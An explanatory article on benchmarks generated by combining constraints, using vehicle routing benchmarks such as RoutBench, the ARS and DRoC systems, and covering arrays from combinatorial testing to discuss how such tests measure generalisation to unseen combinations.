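# Benchmarks built by combining constraints, and how they test generalisation to unseen combinations

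## What it means to build a benchmark from combined constraints

A benchmark is a set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers, used to compare programs or to follow progress over time. People write or collect most benchmarks one problem at a time, but some designers choose a few elements, such as rules that a solution must obey, and use a program to combine them into hundreds or thousands of different kinds of problem. Researchers can then develop a solver on some of the combinations and test it on the rest. If it does well, researchers hope it has learned something about the elements themselves and not just about the problems used to develop it.

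Constraints are the usual elements, but a grammar rule or a type of robot arm can do the same job, so "building block" serves as the general word. (Research on question answering speaks of atoms, and of compounds for their combinations.)

### A delivery fleet

The vehicle routing problem (VRP), which George Dantzig and John Ramser posed in 1959 for petrol deliveries, is to find the cheapest set of routes for vehicles to serve a list of customers from a depot. In its simplest form, any set of routes is allowed as long as it visits every customer. Real fleets face further limits: a vehicle can carry only so much, customers are available only at certain hours, and a driver can cover only so many kilometres in a day.

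In delivery routing, capacity, time windows and distance limits are three constraint types, or classes of requirement that a solution has to meet. A type may come in several versions. All vans may have the same capacity, or each may have its own. A customer may name one time window or offer a choice of two. A distance limit may apply to each route or to the fleet's total. A combination is the set of constraints that the designer imposes together, with at most one version of each type. The kind of problem it defines is called a variant. For example, "vans of equal capacity, one time window per customer" is a variant, without specific addresses or numbers. The designer turns it into an instance, which a solver can work on, by filling in the details, such as the locations of 100 customers, a capacity of 50 parcels per van, and a window from nine to eleven for the bakery.

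Each of the three constraint types can be absent, present in its first version or present in its second, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. One of these is the plain routing problem with no constraints, which leaves 26 variants. Six have one constraint, twelve have two and eight have all three. In general, we can count the variants by adding 1 to the number of versions of each type, multiplying the results and subtracting 1.

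| Constraint types | One version each | Two versions each | Three versions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 26 | 63 |
| 4 | 15 | 80 | 255 |
| 6 | 63 | 728 | 4,095 |
| 8 | 255 | 6,560 | 65,535 |

Adding a new constraint type multiplies the total, while adding a third version of one type only raises it from 26 to 35. RoutBench, the routing benchmark discussed in the next section, has six types of constraint in four versions each, which by this rule allow 15,624 combinations. As the list of variants grows, problems with many constraints also come to make up most of it. With six types in two versions each, only 12 of the 728 variants have a single constraint, and a variant drawn at random has about four.

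Whether to count the base problem, with no added constraints, as a variant is a matter of convention. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count it in *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization using LLMs*, where each subset of a library of optional constraints is added to the base problem to define a variant. Their four routing constraints, with one version each, give 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 16 variants.

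### From building blocks to tasks

Designers build these benchmarks in four steps, though not always in the same order. They choose the building blocks, discard combinations whose constraints cannot all be satisfied at once, sample from the rest, and attach a verifier, a program that checks whether a solution satisfies each constraint.

Constraints are compatible when at least one solution satisfies them all. Some pairs are incompatible by definition, such as a rule that every van returns to the depot and a rule that none does. More often, the conflict comes from the values chosen, as when a customer two hours away wants a delivery within one hour of opening time. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) builds 50 routing variants from six constraint types and warns that badly chosen values can leave them with no feasible solution.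 Xie and colleagues redraw an instance if a van could not serve some customer and get back in time, even with no other stops. For *ASP-Bench*, a set of logic problems, Szeider (2026) often writes a solution first and then builds constraints around it, which guarantees at least one answer. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep impossible cases in *MathConstraint*. In its main set, 30.7% of problems have no solution, and the right answer is to say so.

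A designer can use every variant when there are 16 but has to sample when there are thousands, and a careless sample may never put two particular constraints together. What the designer combines also matters. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) combines about 45 industry settings with five company sizes, five levels of urgency, five regions and five specialisations, giving roughly 28,000 starting points for each of ten kinds of planning problem. An agent based on a large language model (LLM) turns a starting point into a concrete problem, which Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, then solves. The designers discard any problem whose answer Gurobi cannot prove optimal, and sample 20 of each kind from the rest. The 28,000 starting points are business settings, and the agent chooses the constraints within each one, so the figure does not measure how many combinations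 of constraints the benchmark covers.

For the delivery fleet, a verifier adds up the load of each van, follows the clock from stop to stop and sums the distances. It does not compare the routes with a model answer, since many sets of routes may be acceptable. Researchers usually measure quality separately, as a gap, which is the percentage by which a solution is worse than the one a trusted reference solver finds. For example, routes of 105 km against a reference of 100 km have a gap of 5%. A solution can meet every constraint and still fall short of the optimum. On the vehicle routing problems of Tso and colleagues, six models from early 2026 met every constraint 41.7% of the time on average, but never came within 0.1% of the optimum.

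### What can be new in a test

Suppose a solver has trained on three variants of the delivery problem: capacity alone, capacity with time windows, and capacity with distance limits. In all three, each van holds 50 parcels. A test can differ from this training in at least five ways.

| What is new | In the delivery example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Capacity and time windows, with tomorrow's customers | The solver learned the variant and did not memorise particular cases |
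| The combination | Time windows with distance limits | It can apply together constraints that it never met together |
| The number of constraints | All three at once | Its skill survives a heavier load than it trained on |
| The parameter values | Vans that hold 10 parcels, or 500 | It learned capacity as a rule, not habits that suit one number |
| The constraint type | Some parcels need collecting before delivery | It can act on a requirement that played no part in its training |

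A held-out combination is one that the developers kept out of training, although each of its building blocks appeared there separately. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) uses 21 routing variants, and its held-out variants pair modules that all occur in training but never together. A held-out constraint type is one that does not appear in training at all. Both kinds of test are zero-shot if the solver gets no further training on the new variant. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), which tests models on puzzles that transform strings of letters, also includes an intermediate category for sequences of transformations that training covered only in part.

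These distinctions matter because performance can differ sharply from one kind of novelty to the next. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has matched training and test sets for three kinds in mathematics. The first is harder cases of a familiar problem, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. The second is problems that combine two skills the model has practised separately, such as finding the common factor of two polynomials after exercises on common factors of integers and on roots of polynomials. The third is problems that need a new strategy. Further training of Qwen language models brought clear gains on harder cases, limited gains on combined skills and little or nothing on new strategies, a difference that a single average would have hidden. Those models date from mid-2025, and today's would surely score higher.

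Many tests unintentionally introduce several kinds of novelty at once. For example, the solver of Xie and colleagues consists of routing rules that a language model writes and improves using feedback from only the four single-constraint variants. Every held-out combination therefore also has more constraints than anything in training, so one cannot tell whether the difficulty comes from the unfamiliar combination or the number of constraints. The test instances also have 100 customers instead of the 50 used in training, but this change affects familiar and unfamiliar variants alike. Comparing raw route lengths can also mislead, because the unfamiliar variants have longer routes on average. The mean route length under the learned rules rises from 21.60 on the four familiar variants to 22.11 on the twelve unfamiliar ones, which could be mistaken for a small failure to generalise. A simple rule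 that always drives to the nearest permitted customer, without any training, shows a similar rise, from 23.04 to 23.69.

New parameter values can be among the hardest kinds of novelty in the table, even though they seem the mildest. *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested neural solvers trained with a vehicle capacity of 50 and changed only the capacity. The gap of one solver, POMO, rose from 3.66% to 20.26% at capacity 10 and to 34.12% at capacity 500. With 100 customers who want five units each on average, a van that holds 500 can serve nearly everyone in one trip. Capacity is then no longer a binding constraint, meaning one that changes the answer, and the task becomes the travelling salesman problem, the search for a single shortest tour. A version of POMO trained on that problem had a gap of only 2.5%. When Luo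 and colleagues trained on randomly varied capacities, with some changes to the network, the average gap over seven capacities fell to 1.86%, so much of the weakness came from the narrow training.

Non-binding constraints also spoil tests of new combinations. In the routing data of Xie and colleagues, the nearest-customer rule has a mean cost of 13.68 when vans need not return to the depot, and adding a distance limit leaves that mean unchanged. The limit seems to bind rarely there, so a good score on that pair is little evidence of an ability to combine constraints.

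To handle a held-out constraint type, a solver needs both skill and a design that lets it take in the new rule. Many neural routing solvers identify a problem by tags from a fixed list. *URS* (2025) argues that no list can cover every variant, because the possible constraints are open-ended and combine freely. A language model can at least read a description of the new rule.

### Why designers generate their tasks

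A person could write 26 variants by hand. The case for generating them with a program is that fixed lists of questions lose their value, partly because the questions leak into training data. Language models train on much of the public internet, where test questions often appear with their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company probed could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for some of the benchmark's 500 software repairs, which come from public projects. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark validity, considers such contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Keeping questions secret helps less than it used to. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) judges that hidden test sets largely worked before language models, but it lists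 calls to a company's closed model among the ways questions now reach training data.

Benchmarks also become less useful for telling the best models apart as the models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found that on 29 of them the best models' scores were so close that the benchmark could barely rank them.

A benchmark can use a generator to produce new questions instead of relying on a fixed set. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model turn an existing question into three pieces of code: a template with blanks, a generator that picks valid values for the blanks, and a program that computes the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes n apples and k given away, with k smaller than n and the answer n − k. The paper applies this method to AIME 2024, an American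 school competition whose questions have circulated widely. Accuracy fell for all 16 models tested, from a mean of 84.46% on the original questions to 70.25% on fresh instances of the same computations. Mean accuracy hardly changed on an easy set, or on a hard set that few people had copied. Familiarity with the original AIME questions explains this pattern much better than a fault in the rewriting would.

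The same method can also make a benchmark harder. Pati and colleagues generate puzzles from 39 adjustable problem types. The leading models scored between 72.6% and 87.6% on their easier set, and between 18.5% and 66.9% on a new set with harder settings. Part of that drop comes from how the puzzles were selected, because the harder set includes only those that at least one leading model got wrong. The wider spread of scores still helps distinguish the models.

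The other advantage of these benchmarks is that a program can check the answers, provided that it checks the right thing. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models kept failing, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and many of those tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. In a combined-constraint benchmark, the designer states the constraints first and derives both the task and the check from them, which makes a mismatch between the two less likely.

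Generating questions from templates does not by itself stop a benchmark from wearing out. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in wear between 14 benchmarks made from templates and 46 others. Templates help if someone keeps drawing new questions from them, but a fixed set of generated questions will presumably age like any other. A good verifier does not guarantee difficulty either. In the paper that introduced Szeider's benchmark, an agent that could run and correct its own code solved all 128 problems.

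Anyone can also use a public generator to produce training data, and a model trained on thousands of its instances may do well on fresh ones without having memorised any of them. Held-out combinations are a stricter test, but only if the tester knows which combinations were in the training data. Researchers who train their own routing solver know this exactly, while outsiders testing a commercial language model can only guess.

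## RoutBench: 1,000 routing problems from 24 constraints

RoutBench extends the delivery-fleet example to six constraint types with four versions each. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it to test systems that read a routing problem in plain language and write a program to solve it. They say earlier tests of such systems used at most a few dozen simple problems. Their paper, *ARS*, also introduces one such system, the Automatic Routing Solver (ARS), in which a language model writes only the part of the program that handles constraints.

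### The constraints and the count

The designers took the six types from the routing literature. Each has a plain version and three more complicated ones.

| Constraint type | Plain version | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle capacity | No load exceeds the vehicle's capacity | At least three routes carry under 100 units; some customers also want a second kind of goods; one customer's demand grows with the distance already driven |
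| Distance limit | No route is longer than 150 units | The limit is 200, with at least three routes under 150; one stop resets the remaining range; one stop halves it |
| Time windows | The vehicle reaches each customer within a set window | One route starts late; one customer offers a second window; service at one customer takes longer the later the vehicle arrives |
| Pickup and delivery | One customer hands over 10 units, which need free space | At least three routes also carry under 100 units; there are two kinds of goods; the amount to collect grows with the distance driven |
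| Same vehicle | Two named customers share a route | They share it back to back; they share it in a fixed order; they must not share it |
| Priority | Two named customers have priority | One customer is among the first three stops of some route; three ranked customers come in strict order; the ranking has one level of leeway |

RoutBench's labels can be misleading. A heterogeneous fleet normally has vehicles of different sizes, but RoutBench's "heterogeneous" capacity rule only requires at least three lightly loaded routes. Many of the rules apply to only one or two customers, so a program that ignores such a rule may still satisfy it by chance.

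By the counting rule from the previous section, five options for each of the six types give 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 combinations. Li and colleagues exclude every combination that has both capacity and pickup-and-delivery constraints, because they regard pickup-and-delivery as a form of capacity constraint. There are 4 × 4 ways to choose the excluded pair and 5⁴ = 625 ways to fill the other four types, so this exclusion removes 10,000 combinations and leaves 5,624, each with at most five constraints.

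To split the total by number of constraints, we can treat capacity and pickup-and-delivery as one slot with eight versions, alongside four slots with four versions each. For three constraints, there are 4 × 4³ = 256 combinations that leave the eight-version slot empty and 8 × 6 × 4² = 768 that use it with two of the other four, for a total of 1,024. The second column below is calculated the same way. The third column comes from the paper, and we calculated the last two from the benchmark's design.

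| Constraints | Possible combinations | In RoutBench | Share sampled | In an even sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8 | 33% | 4 |
| 2 | 224 | 92 | 41% | 40 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 400 | 39% | 182 |
| 4 | 2,304 | 263 | 11% | 410 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 237 | 12% | 364 |

### How even the sample is

The table shows that the sampling is uniform only within each half of the benchmark, although the paper describes all 1,000 problems as a uniform sample, representative of the full set. The easy half, RoutBench-S, has 500 of the 1,272 combinations with up to three constraints, and the hard half, RoutBench-H, has 500 of the 4,352 with four or five. An easy combination was therefore about 3.4 times as likely to be included as a hard one. Problems with three constraints are the largest group in RoutBench, at 40%, but make up only 18% of the full set, where problems with four constraints are the most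 common.

Splitting the benchmark into equal halves makes sense because a uniform random sample of 1,000 problems would have only about 226 easy ones. But the average score over the benchmark overstates how well a system would do on a combination drawn at random from the 5,624. ARS with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, solved 73.2% of the easy half and 46.8% of the hard half, which averages to 60.0%. Weighting the two scores by each group's share of the 5,624 combinations lowers the average to about 53%.

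The six types do not appear equally often either. In the full set, capacity and pickup-and-delivery each occur in 2,500 combinations, or 44%, because no combination can include both. Each of the other four occurs in 4,500, or 80%. The hard half is just as unbalanced, since every five-constraint problem must include a distance limit, time windows, a same-vehicle rule and a priority rule.

This affects how to read the paper's error analysis, which counts how many failed problems contained each constraint. Li and colleagues conclude that ARS handles capacity exceptionally well, but part of capacity's low error count must come from its lower frequency. Under the benchmark's design, a hard problem has an 88% chance of including a time window and only a 47% chance of including a capacity limit. Their finding that time windows caused the most errors in the hard half is safer, because distance, same-vehicle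 and priority rules are just as common there.

Only 8 of the 24 constraint versions appear on their own in the sample. If a system fails on a problem that includes one of the other 16, a tester cannot tell from the benchmark results whether the system handles that constraint alone. The next section uses covering arrays to examine whether the sample includes every pair of versions.

### What each problem contains

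Each RoutBench problem consists of an English description, the instance data, and validation code that serves as the verifier. The description is short and literal. One example in the paper states that no route's load may exceed the vehicle's capacity and that customers 7 and 8 must not be on the same route. The language model doesn't have to interpret a business story, so its main task is to turn a list of rules into correct code.

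All the instance data in RoutBench come from C103, a test problem with clustered customers that Marius Solomon published in 1987. RoutBench uses it in sizes of 25, 50 and 100 locations. The problems therefore differ in their constraints and hardly at all in their geography. On this map, plain time windows barely affect the cost of the best routes. With 100 locations, adding them to the capacity problem raises the cost from 817.8 to 826.3, or about 1%. The same constraint could largely determine the routes on a map where neighbouring customers want deliveries at opposite ends of the day.

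A system succeeds on a problem if the routes from its program pass the validation code. Route length does not count, so the success rate measures only whether the program respects the constraints. The benchmark also supplies a best known solution for each instance, so others could calculate the gap in route length. These solutions come from ARS's own search, run with correct constraint code until 1,000 rounds pass without improvement or an hour is up. They are good reference points, but nobody has shown that they are optimal.

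### How ARS works

ARS keeps a small database with one worked example for each constraint type and a blank example for problems with no recognisable constraint. Each worked example has a one-sentence description and a short Python function that checks whether a set of routes satisfies the constraint. To solve a new problem, ARS calls the language model three times.

1. The model reads the problem and picks the relevant examples from the database.
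2. With those examples in view, it writes a checker, a function that returns true or false for any set of routes.
3. From the checker it writes a scorer, which measures how badly a set of routes breaks the rules.

For the problem with customers 7 and 8, the model picks the capacity and same-vehicle examples. The same-vehicle code requires two customers to share a vehicle, which is the opposite of what this problem requires, so the model has to reverse it. The model's scorer adds one point for every unit of excess load and one point for every route that includes both customers.

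The rest of the program is fixed and written by people. It starts from a set of routes, removes some customers, puts them back where they add the least distance, and then tries small changes such as swapping two stops. The search uses the checker and scorer to choose which changes to keep. If the current routes are valid, it accepts new ones that are valid and shorter. If the current routes break a rule, it accepts new ones that are valid or have a lower violation score. The search can therefore pass through invalid routes on its way to valid ones, which helps when valid routes are rare.

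This division of labour makes the model's task much easier. Li and colleagues also used a simple prompt to have GPT-4o write programs for three established optimisation tools: the commercial Gurobi and CPLEX, and Google's free OR-Tools. It succeeded less often than when it wrote for ARS's search, and needed more code. A checker for time windows only has to track the time along a route, while Gurobi needs the same rule written as a system of inequalities. The fixed search also produces reasonable routes. On 99 standard capacity problems, its average gap to the optimum was 1.80%, compared with 2.00% for OR-Tools and 3.19% for Gurobi, though specialised routing programs had gaps close to zero.

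### What ARS achieved

Besides RoutBench, Li and colleagues used 48 "common problems", which are all the permitted combinations of the six plain versions, including the problem with no constraints. They compared ARS with seven general methods of getting code from a language model. Standard prompting asks for the program, and the others add a routine such as reasoning step by step, reflecting on failures or repairing code from error messages. Every method used GPT-4o and ARS's search, so only the constraint code differed.

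| Method | 48 common problems | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 41.67% | 37.6% | 11.6% |
| Chain of thought | 37.50% | 37.4% | 13.4% |
| Reflexion | 45.83% | 41.8% | 15.2% |
| Progressive-Hint Prompting | 33.33% | 32.6% | 11.2% |
| Chain-of-Experts | 37.50% | 34.2% | 11.4% |
| Self-debug | 43.75% | 34.6% | 10.8% |
| Self-verification | 43.75% | 34.0% | 15.6% |
| ARS | 91.67% | 73.2% | 46.8% |

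Most failures came from programs that ran but followed the wrong rules. On the hard half, 41.4% of ARS's programs ran but did not produce valid routes, while 11.8% stopped with an error. With standard prompting, 72.6% ran but did not produce valid routes.

The database accounts for most of ARS's lead. When Li and colleagues removed it, success on the common problems fell from 91.67% to 35.42%, slightly below standard prompting. When they kept the database but skipped the selection step, so that the model saw all six examples every time, success fell to 62.50%, evidently because irrelevant examples mislead the model. The selection step helps less as problems gain constraints, because the model tends to pick too many examples. For problems with five constraints, it chose 5.63 of the six on average.

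The baselines also lacked the database's definition of the plain priority rule, which labels two customers "priority points" without explaining what priority requires. The database code for this rule forbids a route from visiting a priority customer after an ordinary one. The validation code presumably uses the same reading, so a method without the database has to guess it. Priority rules appear in half of the common problems, and no baseline solved more than half of the common problems. The paper does not break down the baselines' failures by constraint, but the 46-point lead over the best baseline on these problems may reflect missing information as well as better reasoning.

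Any system that sometimes gets a constraint wrong will do worse on the hard half, where problems have more constraints. As a rough estimate, if errors were independent and equally likely for every constraint, ARS's 73.2% on the easy half would imply a success rate of about 89% per constraint and about 61% on the hard half. The actual figure for the hard half was much lower, at 46.8%, so with GPT-4o, combining constraints seems to have caused difficulties beyond those of the individual constraints.

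That extra penalty was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024 and the strongest of the four models tested. Over three runs it averaged 78.07% on the easy half and 63.53% on the hard half, where the same calculation predicts about 67%. Letting the model repair its code from error messages raised the hard-half score to 68.8%, above all three ordinary runs. The easy-half score with repair was 78.8%, within the range of those runs.

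### What "unseen" means here

Li and colleagues present RoutBench as a test on unseen routing problems, but it has no training set to formally define which problems are unseen. Nobody outside the companies that trained the language models knows which of the 24 constraints, or which combinations of them, appeared in the original training data.

The ARS database has a worked example of every constraint type, so RoutBench contains no held-out constraint type in the sense of the previous section. The two examples for capacity and pickup-and-delivery have the same wording as the plain versions in the test, including the customer's number and the 10 units to collect. The other four differ from the plain versions only in their numbers or phrasing.

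The database covers each constraint separately but shows no two together, so the common problems almost entirely test new combinations. RoutBench also tests new versions of constraints, since most of its problems include at least one version for which ARS has no example. Given the benchmark's design, only about 15 of the 1,000 problems should consist entirely of plain versions.

Comparing the two sets gives a rough idea of how much this second kind of novelty lowers scores. The common problems have 2.7 constraints on average and the easy half has 2.8, so the number of constraints can hardly explain a difference. ARS scores 18 points lower on the easy half than on the common problems, while standard prompting, which uses no examples, scores only 4 points lower. This suggests that the unfamiliar versions are not much harder in themselves and that ARS does worse mainly because it lacks a matching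 example. The comparison is inexact because one set has only 48 problems, which leaves a margin of several points, and the baselines scored low on both sets. Still, adapting an example to a new version seems to have been harder for ARS than combining constraints it had examples for.

### DRoC and its 48 variants

*DRoC* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that gives a cleaner test of new combinations, on a smaller scale. A language model writes programs that call an existing solver, usually OR-Tools. It first tries without looking anything up. If the program fails, the model decides whether to repair the code using the error message or search the solver's documentation and sample code. To search, it splits the problem's name into its constraints, looks up each one separately, filters out irrelevant results and writes a new program using the rest. It gets four attempts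 in all.

The separate searches help because a single search for an "open capacitated vehicle routing problem" mostly finds material on capacity and misses the rule that vehicles need not return to the depot. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the separate searches with a single search for the whole problem, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 45.83% to 35.42%. GPT-4o on its own scored 20.83%.

The test set has 48 variants built from nine constraints, such as multiple depots, time windows and a limit on how many vehicles can load at once. These are a selection from the 511 possible combinations, and none has more than four constraints. Each variant has one small, handmade instance. A program counts as correct if it returns the same objective value as the reference solution. This is stricter than RoutBench's rule in that valid but longer routes fail. It can also be more lenient, because a program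 that omits a constraint still passes if that constraint is not binding on the one instance.

In the most informative experiment, which used Gurobi, Jiang and colleagues limited the searchable material to programs for ten simple variants, each with at most one added constraint. With this material, GPT-4o got 15 of 48 variants right, up from 1 without it. At least five of the 15 were not among the ten examples, so the model did more than copy complete programs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 6 to 15. As with RoutBench, the models may have seen some of the combinations in training.

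### Later results

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and scores for newer ones on RoutBench are hard to find. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes the benchmark in its survey of evaluation methods, but newer systems have mostly reported results on other sets of problems. Results on different sets are easy to confuse. For example, the common problems of Li and colleagues and the test set of DRoC are different sets, though both have 48 variants.

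Another set of 48 comes from *An Agentic Framework with LLMs for Solving Complex Vehicle Routing Problems* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Its system, AFL, uses several copies of a language model to write, criticise and repair a complete routing program, with no outside solver. The paper compares AFL with earlier systems on 17 variants: the travelling salesman problem, and the capacity problem with every combination of time windows, distance limits, open routes and a rule that deliveries come before pickups. With GPT-4.1, AFL produced valid routes on all 17, while DRoC did so on three. DRoC's success rate is 17.6% here and 45.83% in its own paper, but the two papers use different variants and define success differently, so the figures do not contradict each other.

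AFL's valid routes are not always good. On the 16 capacity variants with 100 customers, AFL's gap to a leading specialised program ranged from 0.65% to 7.54%, even with its longest search. The largest gap was on open routes with deliveries first. Adding a distance limit to that problem left the reference objective value unchanged at 10.34, but AFL's gap fell to 2.32%. AFL writes a separate program for each variant, and some are better than others, so a result on a single variant may reflect chance in how the program was written as much as the difficulty of the constraints.

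Zhang and colleagues say they left ARS out of the comparison because its source code was unavailable. They also criticise ARS for checking validity only after the search has finished, but the ARS paper describes using the checker at every step of the search.

*Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLM Agents for Complex Vehicle Routing Problems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent result on DRoC's nine constraints. Its system adds a memory of past successes and failures, and a small neural network that learns when to repair code, search the documentation or consult the memory. The system solved eight more of the 48 variants than DRoC, a gain of 16.67 percentage points. The paper counts any valid solution as a success, which is an easier standard than matching the best cost. Because the system learns from earlier routing problems, how new a variant is to it depends on which problems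 it has already worked on.

General-purpose models have improved too. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* has models write Gurobi code for 21 problem variants, each described in words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on the first attempt about 65% of the time, and a much smaller model reached 93% after training on 18 of the variants. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than Sonnet 4.5 and would very probably do much better on RoutBench than the 2024 models did.

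## Covering arrays: guaranteeing that every pair of constraints is tested

A random sample like RoutBench's can leave out a pair of constraints, and a solver could then fail on that pair without anyone noticing. Software engineers have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, because a program with many settings has far more combinations than anyone can test. In their method, combinatorial interaction testing, they choose a small set of tests that together contain every pair of settings, or every group of three or four.

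### Why small groups of settings matter

In combinatorial testing, a factor is anything a tester can vary, and its values are the options. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. A test must combine those two values to find the fault, but the other settings don't matter. Each test of a device with 20 settings covers 190 pairs of values, so a few tests can check many pairs.

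Many real software failures depend on only one or two conditions, but some need more. Kuhn and his co-authors, from the US standards institute NIST and from NASA, collected failure records from several kinds of software. Among recalls of medical devices, 109 reports had enough detail to show how many conditions had to coincide. Testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of those faults, and the most complex one needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where it exposed over 80% of the faults in the planning itself but only about half of those in the engine and interface. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore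 recommends testing combinations of four to six values where strong assurance is needed.

All this evidence comes from human-written programs, which either contain a given fault or don't. A language model may handle a pair of constraints correctly nine times out of ten, or fail because a problem has many constraints rather than because any two of them clash. Testing every pair is still useful, but the software records are weak evidence that it will expose nearly every failure in a language model.

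### Building a covering array

A covering array is a list of tests in which, for any t factors, every combination of their values occurs at least once. The number t is called the array's strength, so an array of strength 2 contains every pair. Orthogonal arrays, an older design from statistics, must contain each combination equally often. Covering arrays are often smaller because they don't have to meet that condition.

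For samples that fall short of this standard, t-way coverage measures how close they come:

t-way coverage = different valid t-way combinations in the sample ÷ all valid t-way combinations

A combination is valid if the benchmark's rules permit it. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) gives an example with an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl. Each animal is described by whether it has hair, whether it bears live young or lays eggs, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. Three features with two values each give 12 possible pairs of values, and the four animals cover 10 of them, a two-way coverage of 0.83. No animal in the set both has hair and lays eggs, a pair that adding a platypus would cover, and none both lays eggs and lives in the ocean, which adding a herring would cover.

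RoutBench is a larger example, with 2,048 possible combinations of five constraints. One factor, the capacity or pickup-and-delivery rule, has eight values, and the other four factors have four values each. The eight-valued factor forms 8 × 4 = 32 pairs of values with each of the other four, or 128 in all. The four smaller factors can be matched with each other in six ways, each giving 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values. This adds 96 pairs, for a total of 224.

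Covering all the pairs takes at least 32 tests, because the eight-valued factor and the distance limit alone have 32 pairs, and each test can contain only one of them. Counting ten pairs per test gives a weaker lower bound of 23. The following table shows that 32 tests are enough. Each cell is one test, and its three digits give the versions of the time-window, same-vehicle and priority rules, in that order.

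| Capacity (C) or pickup (P) rule | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 | 4 4 4 |
| C2 | 1 2 2 | 2 1 1 | 3 4 4 | 4 3 3 |
| C3 | 2 3 4 | 1 4 3 | 4 1 2 | 3 2 1 |
| C4 | 2 4 3 | 1 3 4 | 4 2 1 | 3 1 2 |
| P1 | 3 1 3 | 4 2 4 | 1 3 1 | 2 4 2 |
| P2 | 3 2 4 | 4 1 3 | 1 4 2 | 2 3 1 |
| P3 | 4 3 2 | 3 4 1 | 2 1 4 | 1 2 3 |
| P4 | 4 4 1 | 3 3 2 | 2 2 3 | 1 1 4 |

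For example, the cell for C3 and Distance 2 combines the third capacity rule and second distance limit with time-window rule 1, same-vehicle rule 4 and priority rule 3. Every pair that involves the eight-valued factor occurs once, and every other pair occurs twice. If the designer dropped one of the 32 problems because it had no solution, the test set would lose four pairs. The array alone is also not enough to identify the cause of a failure, since any of the ten pairs in a failed test could be responsible.

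Designers can't always reach the theoretical minimum. For factors with ten values each, the same argument gives a minimum of 100 tests, but Kuhn and his co-authors cite a tool that needed 180 for 20 such factors. As of January 2026, there was no general formula for the smallest possible array, according to *A Remark on Downlink Massive Random Access* (2026), which applies covering arrays to wireless networks. If the strength and the number of values stay the same, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

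### What random samples and pairwise arrays miss

On average, 32 different combinations drawn at random from the 2,048 contain about 166 of the 224 pairs, or 74%. A random sample needs about 230 combinations for a 95% chance of containing every pair, seven times as many as the array. RoutBench is big enough that this difference doesn't matter, because its 237 problems with five constraints would probably cover every pair by themselves, and the smaller problems make a missing pair almost impossible. A covering array is more useful when each test uses a lot of resources, such as an hour of a robot's time.

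The guarantee stops at pairs, as the next table shows for the same 32 tests.

| Values combined | Possible combinations | In the 32 tests | Coverage | Tests needed for full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 224 | 224 | 100% | 32 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 320 | 31% | At least 128 |
| 4 | 2,304 | 160 | 7% | At least 512 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 32 | 1.6% | 2,048 |

Suppose a solver can handle any two of three constraints (a late-starting route, two customers in a fixed order and a strict priority ranking) but mixes them up when all three apply. The array may contain no test with all three. It covers trios of constraints hardly better than random selection, which covers about 27% of them on average with 32 combinations.

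### Comparing a test set with its training set

Coverage compares a sample with everything that is possible. A test of generalisation also needs a comparison with the training data. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC):

t-way SDCC = different t-way combinations in the test set but not in the training set ÷ different t-way combinations in the test set

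It is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the test and 1 if they contain none. Here is a small example with the delivery fleet:

| Set | Van capacity | Time windows per customer | Distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Equal | One | Per route |
| Training | Equal | Choice of two | Fleet total |
| Training | Varies by van | One | Fleet total |
| Test | Varies by van | Choice of two | Fleet total |
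| Test | Equal | One | Fleet total |

The two test variants contain six different pairs. Five also occur in training, but varying capacities with a choice of two windows does not, so the two-way SDCC is 1/6, or about 0.17. The one-way SDCC is 0 because each individual version occurs in training, and the three-way SDCC is 1 because neither test variant occurs there as a whole. The last variant in the table is a held-out combination even though all its pairs occur in training.

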